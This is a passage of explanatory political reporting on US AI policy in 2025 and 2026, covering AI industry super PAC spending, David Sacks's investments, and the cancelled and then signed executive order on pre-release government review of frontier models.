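Investors were also spending money on elections. The Post reported on November 24 that Andreessen and Horowitz had launched a $100 million political group to defeat candidates who supported AI laws the two investors considered burdensome. The group, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. It has since received more than $140 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million in 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

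By October 26, 2026, the network had spent about $27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on general elections, supporting candidates from both parties. It spent $8.16 million, almost a quarter of the total, opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety bill. After the November elections, Transformer judged in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and groups favoring safety rules had done well. It also found that AI had probably decided few races, so the results are weak evidence of what the money could achieve when voters care about the subject.

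The investors' political network was separate from the White House. Sacks championed another group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend more than $100 million and was closer to Trump, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Stewart, the head of AFPI's project, helped found Public First, a network that opposed Leading the Future.

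### Sacks's investments

The most detailed reporting on Sacks's finances came from The New York Times. On November 30, 2025, five of its reporters wrote that he had 708 tech investments, including at least 449 in AI-related companies that his policies could help. They also reported that some of his advice had gone against national security recommendations and alarmed colleagues. AlterNet's *'Tech bros out of control'* quotes these findings at length.

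Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House had given Sacks ethics waivers that let him do so. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but NPR found in public documents that he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in tech companies with AI ties. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the waivers were a "sham", lacked rigorous analysis and worked like a pardon in advance.

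Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. His lawyers sent threatening letters to the Times, which stood by its reporting. Dozens of friends in the industry defended him on X, including Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, who said he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary".

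Sacks may well have lost money by selling some investments and still have stood to gain from the ones he kept. Craft's holdings include the weapons maker Anduril and the coding startup Replit, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by a watchdog group. The Times's count measures how much he had at stake but doesn't show that he gave any particular advice for money. Before he took the job, he had told investors that AI needed little from government. An order against state laws would also help most of the AI industry, so it is hard to connect to any single investment.

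Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a leading populist, told NPR that Sacks's judgment was a "bigger problem" for him than the conflicts. He also said he had seen no plan from the administration's AI advisers to reduce the technology's risks.

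## The AI security order, cancelled in May 2026 and signed in June

Sacks stepped down as AI and crypto czar in late March 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, officials who had spent a year removing AI rules were planning for the government to examine new models before their public release.

Anthropic didn't release Mythos to the public because it feared that hackers could use the model for devastating attacks on critical infrastructure, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems.

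The White House was already controlling access to Mythos informally. Kahn cited press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, but officials had paid less attention to who could use it.

They also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested models that companies volunteered, to stay in charge. But the intelligence agencies wanted the job, and the center's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves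 drugs. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Populists wanted something close to Hassett's idea. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before their release.

### What the draft would have done

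The White House settled on a much weaker plan. Axios published the draft after Trump cancelled the signing, so readers could check the reporting against the text. The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) showed in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that most of the draft concerned the government's own defenses. Trump would have told agencies to secure civilian networks and hire more cybersecurity staff. The Treasury would have run a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could work together to find and patch software flaws.

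Section 3 set out the pre-release review. A developer could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, would lead the classified tests to decide this. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government and selected "trusted partners" access up to 90 days before release, so they could look for dangerous abilities and fix vulnerable systems.

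The drafters expected people to call this a licensing scheme, so they wrote that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Biden had required companies to report test results. This draft asked companies to hand over the models themselves but required nothing of them.

Even under a voluntary system, a company that took part might release its model later than a competitor that didn't. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so 90-day reviews could overlap and overwhelm the testers. Officials could also favor some companies when choosing trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks, but accepted that reasonable people could disagree.

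### Sacks changes his position

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *Silicon override* (2026) reprints the Post's account without a byline.

Science adviser Michael Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, who had all worked on the draft, briefed Sacks earlier that week. According to one unnamed person, Sacks told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review window. Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) similarly cites a senior White House official who said colleagues had believed Sacks was generally happy with the order and would support it.

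Sacks began raising concerns on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning, the same official said, he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". He didn't respond to Politico's request for comment. The official had reason to blame Sacks, since the cancellation had surprised and embarrassed the people who prepared the order. But the Post and Axios also reported that Sacks had objected directly to Trump.

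Sacks may have changed his mind, or he may have disliked the order all along and told the drafters only that he could tolerate it. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* said Sacks "hated it". Industry pressure may also have mattered. The White House had shared a summary of the order with companies on Tuesday, and three people told Politico that industry officials wanted to cut the window from 90 days to 14.

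The Post gives the fullest account of the argument inside the White House. Sacks mainly objected that companies would come to need the government's approval in practice, even though the order called the review voluntary. The text already ruled out mandatory licensing, but that did not fully answer him, because a company might find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA. The White House had restricted access to Mythos without any licensing law, which supports Sacks's concern about informal pressure but also shows that the pressure existed without an order. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called this informal alternative to an order "opaque and essentially lawless".

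Sacks also warned that reviews would slow American companies and could cause the country to lose its lead over China. Some officials replied that China might use new models to attack the United States if nobody reviewed them first. Both concerns were reasonable, and the choice between them depended partly on how long a review would take.

The disagreement about updates was easier to settle. Sacks said the system could delay small improvements to existing models. The drafters answered that minor updates wouldn't have to wait and that 90 days was a maximum.

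Finally, Sacks feared that a later administration would abuse the system, and he pointed to Biden's rules as a warning. White House officials said that Trump's order wouldn't bind future presidents. They were right about the law, but a future president who wanted mandatory reviews could impose them more easily if the tests and staff already existed. AFP's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Sacks had made a similar point on his podcast that month. He said the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but that "AI ideologues or doomers" wanted to use the model to build permanent government machinery. He also argued that approvals before release would solve a problem "that didn't really exist", because companies were already withholding such models.

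Trump told reporters on Thursday morning that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China. According to the Post, he also said the order "could have been a blocker".

Scheduling may also have contributed. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives couldn't attend on short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta expected to send less senior people.

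### When Musk and Zuckerberg called

The Post's account is less convincing on Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. It opens by reporting that last-minute calls with Sacks and industry leaders helped persuade Trump not to sign. It then names Musk and Zuckerberg among the leaders who warned him about the review system, citing three people familiar with the matter.

Several paragraphs later, the order of events is different. One of those people said Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking with Sacks and other industry leaders. In this person's account, Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives spoke to Trump by phone only "later on Thursday afternoon", and Trump then told his aides he would not go ahead with the order. If this is right, Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls could not have caused the postponement, which Trump had announced that morning. They could still have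 made him less willing to reschedule the signing, which might explain why the source considered them important.

Musk and Meta both denied the account in the Post's opening. Musk wrote on X, "This is false," and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign and that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterward. Both had reason to avoid blame for stopping an order that many of Trump's voters would have liked, but the timing they described matches the Post's later paragraph.

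The Post revised the story at least once. The reprint includes Musk's response, described as posted after publication, in which he disputed the account. It keeps the opening's claim without reconciling it with his response, and it omits Meta's denial.

Other outlets don't settle the question either. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, early enough to influence him. Neither Meta nor Musk's company xAI had responded to its questions. Politico named only Sacks, though one of its sources mentioned opposition from other industry leaders.

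Semafor reported that the three men had persuaded the White House to cancel the order. According to its sources, they did so by appealing to officials who favored faster AI development, at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office. If so, Musk and Zuckerberg could have had some influence without calling Trump first. Semafor's account is hard to reconcile, though, with Musk's claim that he didn't know what was in the order. The next day, Kahn also mentioned efforts to enlist Vance's staff in Fortune, but Kahn's account of the calls relied on earlier press reports, so it adds little independent support.

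There is strong evidence that Sacks's call helped stop the order, but much weaker evidence that Musk's or Zuckerberg's did. OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for the voluntary review, so the cancellation can't be attributed to the AI industry as a whole.

### The order returns

The cancellation lasted 12 days. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Duncan and Zakrzewski (2026) reported in *Trump signs order designed to give government early look* that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross had set out to revive the order. According to two other people, Trump worked out a compromise on June 1 at a meeting with Bessent, Cairncross and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump signed the order in private the next day, without the executives and cameras planned for May.

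WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* supports this account and helps explain the reversal. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't put off a decision forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. WIRED's sources said Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. The signing also allowed Bessent to explore talks with China about a similar system for advanced models.

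Duncan and Zakrzewski found the signed order largely the same as the earlier draft that the Post had obtained. The biggest change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to up to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's "latest victory". But industry officials had asked for 14 days, and the order's supporters kept the government's review of models before release, even though Sacks had warned Trump against any such review.

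The order named many agencies, which probably reflects the earlier fight over who would be in charge. The White House and the Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Treasury Departments would write the classified standards for deciding which models might be dangerous. The NSA would make the final decision about each model. The Treasury kept its clearinghouse, even though one industry source had questioned the department's expertise to Axios. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST usually lead that kind of work. Trump also gave the Pentagon 30 days to strengthen its classified networks and told the Justice Department to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

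Duncan and Zakrzewski wrote that the government would have up to 30 days with a model before the company shared it with other trusted parties, whereas WIRED wrote of 30 days before public release. If trusted partners have to wait until the government finishes, a company that wants their help before launch might need more than 30 days in total.

Sacks endorsed the order in a post on X, calling the shorter window "a game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying releases. He noted that the order prohibited a licensing system and said he didn't believe Trump would allow one, but warned that "bureaucratic mission creep is always a danger". Anthropic called the order an "important step" and said it would help implement it. The same day, the company said it had invited 150 more organizations to join Project Glasswing, Duncan and Zakrzewski reported.

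Ball objected to the secret threshold. He argued that most researchers at the AI companies wouldn't be able to tell whether they were about to cross it, and that they and the public had "a right to know how this works". He and Frazier had earlier proposed a similar period for the government to try out new models, so he wasn't against early testing. The government may have good reason to keep some tests secret, because publishing them could show hackers which abilities worry it most. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies a secret standard evenly, which matters because officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI so differently that spring.

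### The review since June

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to work out the details. There appears to be no public count of the models the NSA has selected, the flaws reviewers have found or the releases they have delayed. That makes it hard to tell whether the system is working, or whether Sacks was right that companies would feel unable to refuse.

There is some evidence that the White House has become more involved in the testing. In November, the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by PBS News as *AP sources*, 2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence, because political officials could in principle press evaluators to help or punish a company.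 The report doesn't establish that anyone has changed a test result.

Trump did not become more worried about AI in general after signing the order. Senior officials met almost daily over the summer to plan possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). But in mid-September, Trump said the fear that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence was a hoax and promised not to let anyone slow development, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*.

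On September 29, the administration announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The accord provided for internal and external reviews, but Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

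Zuckerberg's role in this accord is easier to trace than his role in May. A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cited reports that he pitched the idea there and then wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

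### New people in charge

On June 6, Zakrzewski reported the first of the year's later staff changes in *Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House*. She wrote that Sriram Krishnan would leave at the end of the month to start an outside institution that would influence technology policy, citing one person familiar with his plans. Krishnan soon confirmed his departure on social media but said he would take a break first, according to IANS's *Sriram Krishnan Leaves White House AI Role* (2026). He planned to keep advising the administration from outside.

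Two days after Zakrzewski's story appeared, Sacks warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that concern about the technology was "becoming a panic".

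Wiles coordinated the policy day to day. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, directing the work of the many agencies involved. Her role helps explain how the order could return so soon after Sacks had persuaded Trump to drop it. Sacks could reach the president by phone, but Wiles worked in the White House and could keep the agencies working on a compromise.

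In September Trump announced that he would appoint a new AI adviser, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton had been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vance and Bessent would also be members. Vance's staff had reportedly helped to stop the AI security order in May, and Bessent had worked to revive it before it was signed in June.

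Wiles and Cairncross lost their posts the following month. On November 6, Trump announced that he was moving Wiles to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*), and Stephen Miller became chief of staff. On November 19, the White House confirmed that Cairncross was leaving, during a week of computer failures that grounded flights and shut down a key NSA system.

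Sources disagreed about why Cairncross left. *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) first reported the departure and said he wanted to give Trump time to confirm a successor before January. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) reported that two White House officials told Isenstadt and Curi that Miller had pushed Cairncross out, while two other sources called the departure amicable. The Jerusalem Post's *White House cyber director Sean Cairncross 'fired' by Donald Trump* quoted a person close to the White House as saying Trump "fully supported firing" him.

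Cairncross had already lost much of his influence over AI policy. Cameron and Volz (2026) wrote in *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down* that colleagues saw him as close to Wiles and that he seemed increasingly sidelined after Clayton's appointment. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting cyber director.
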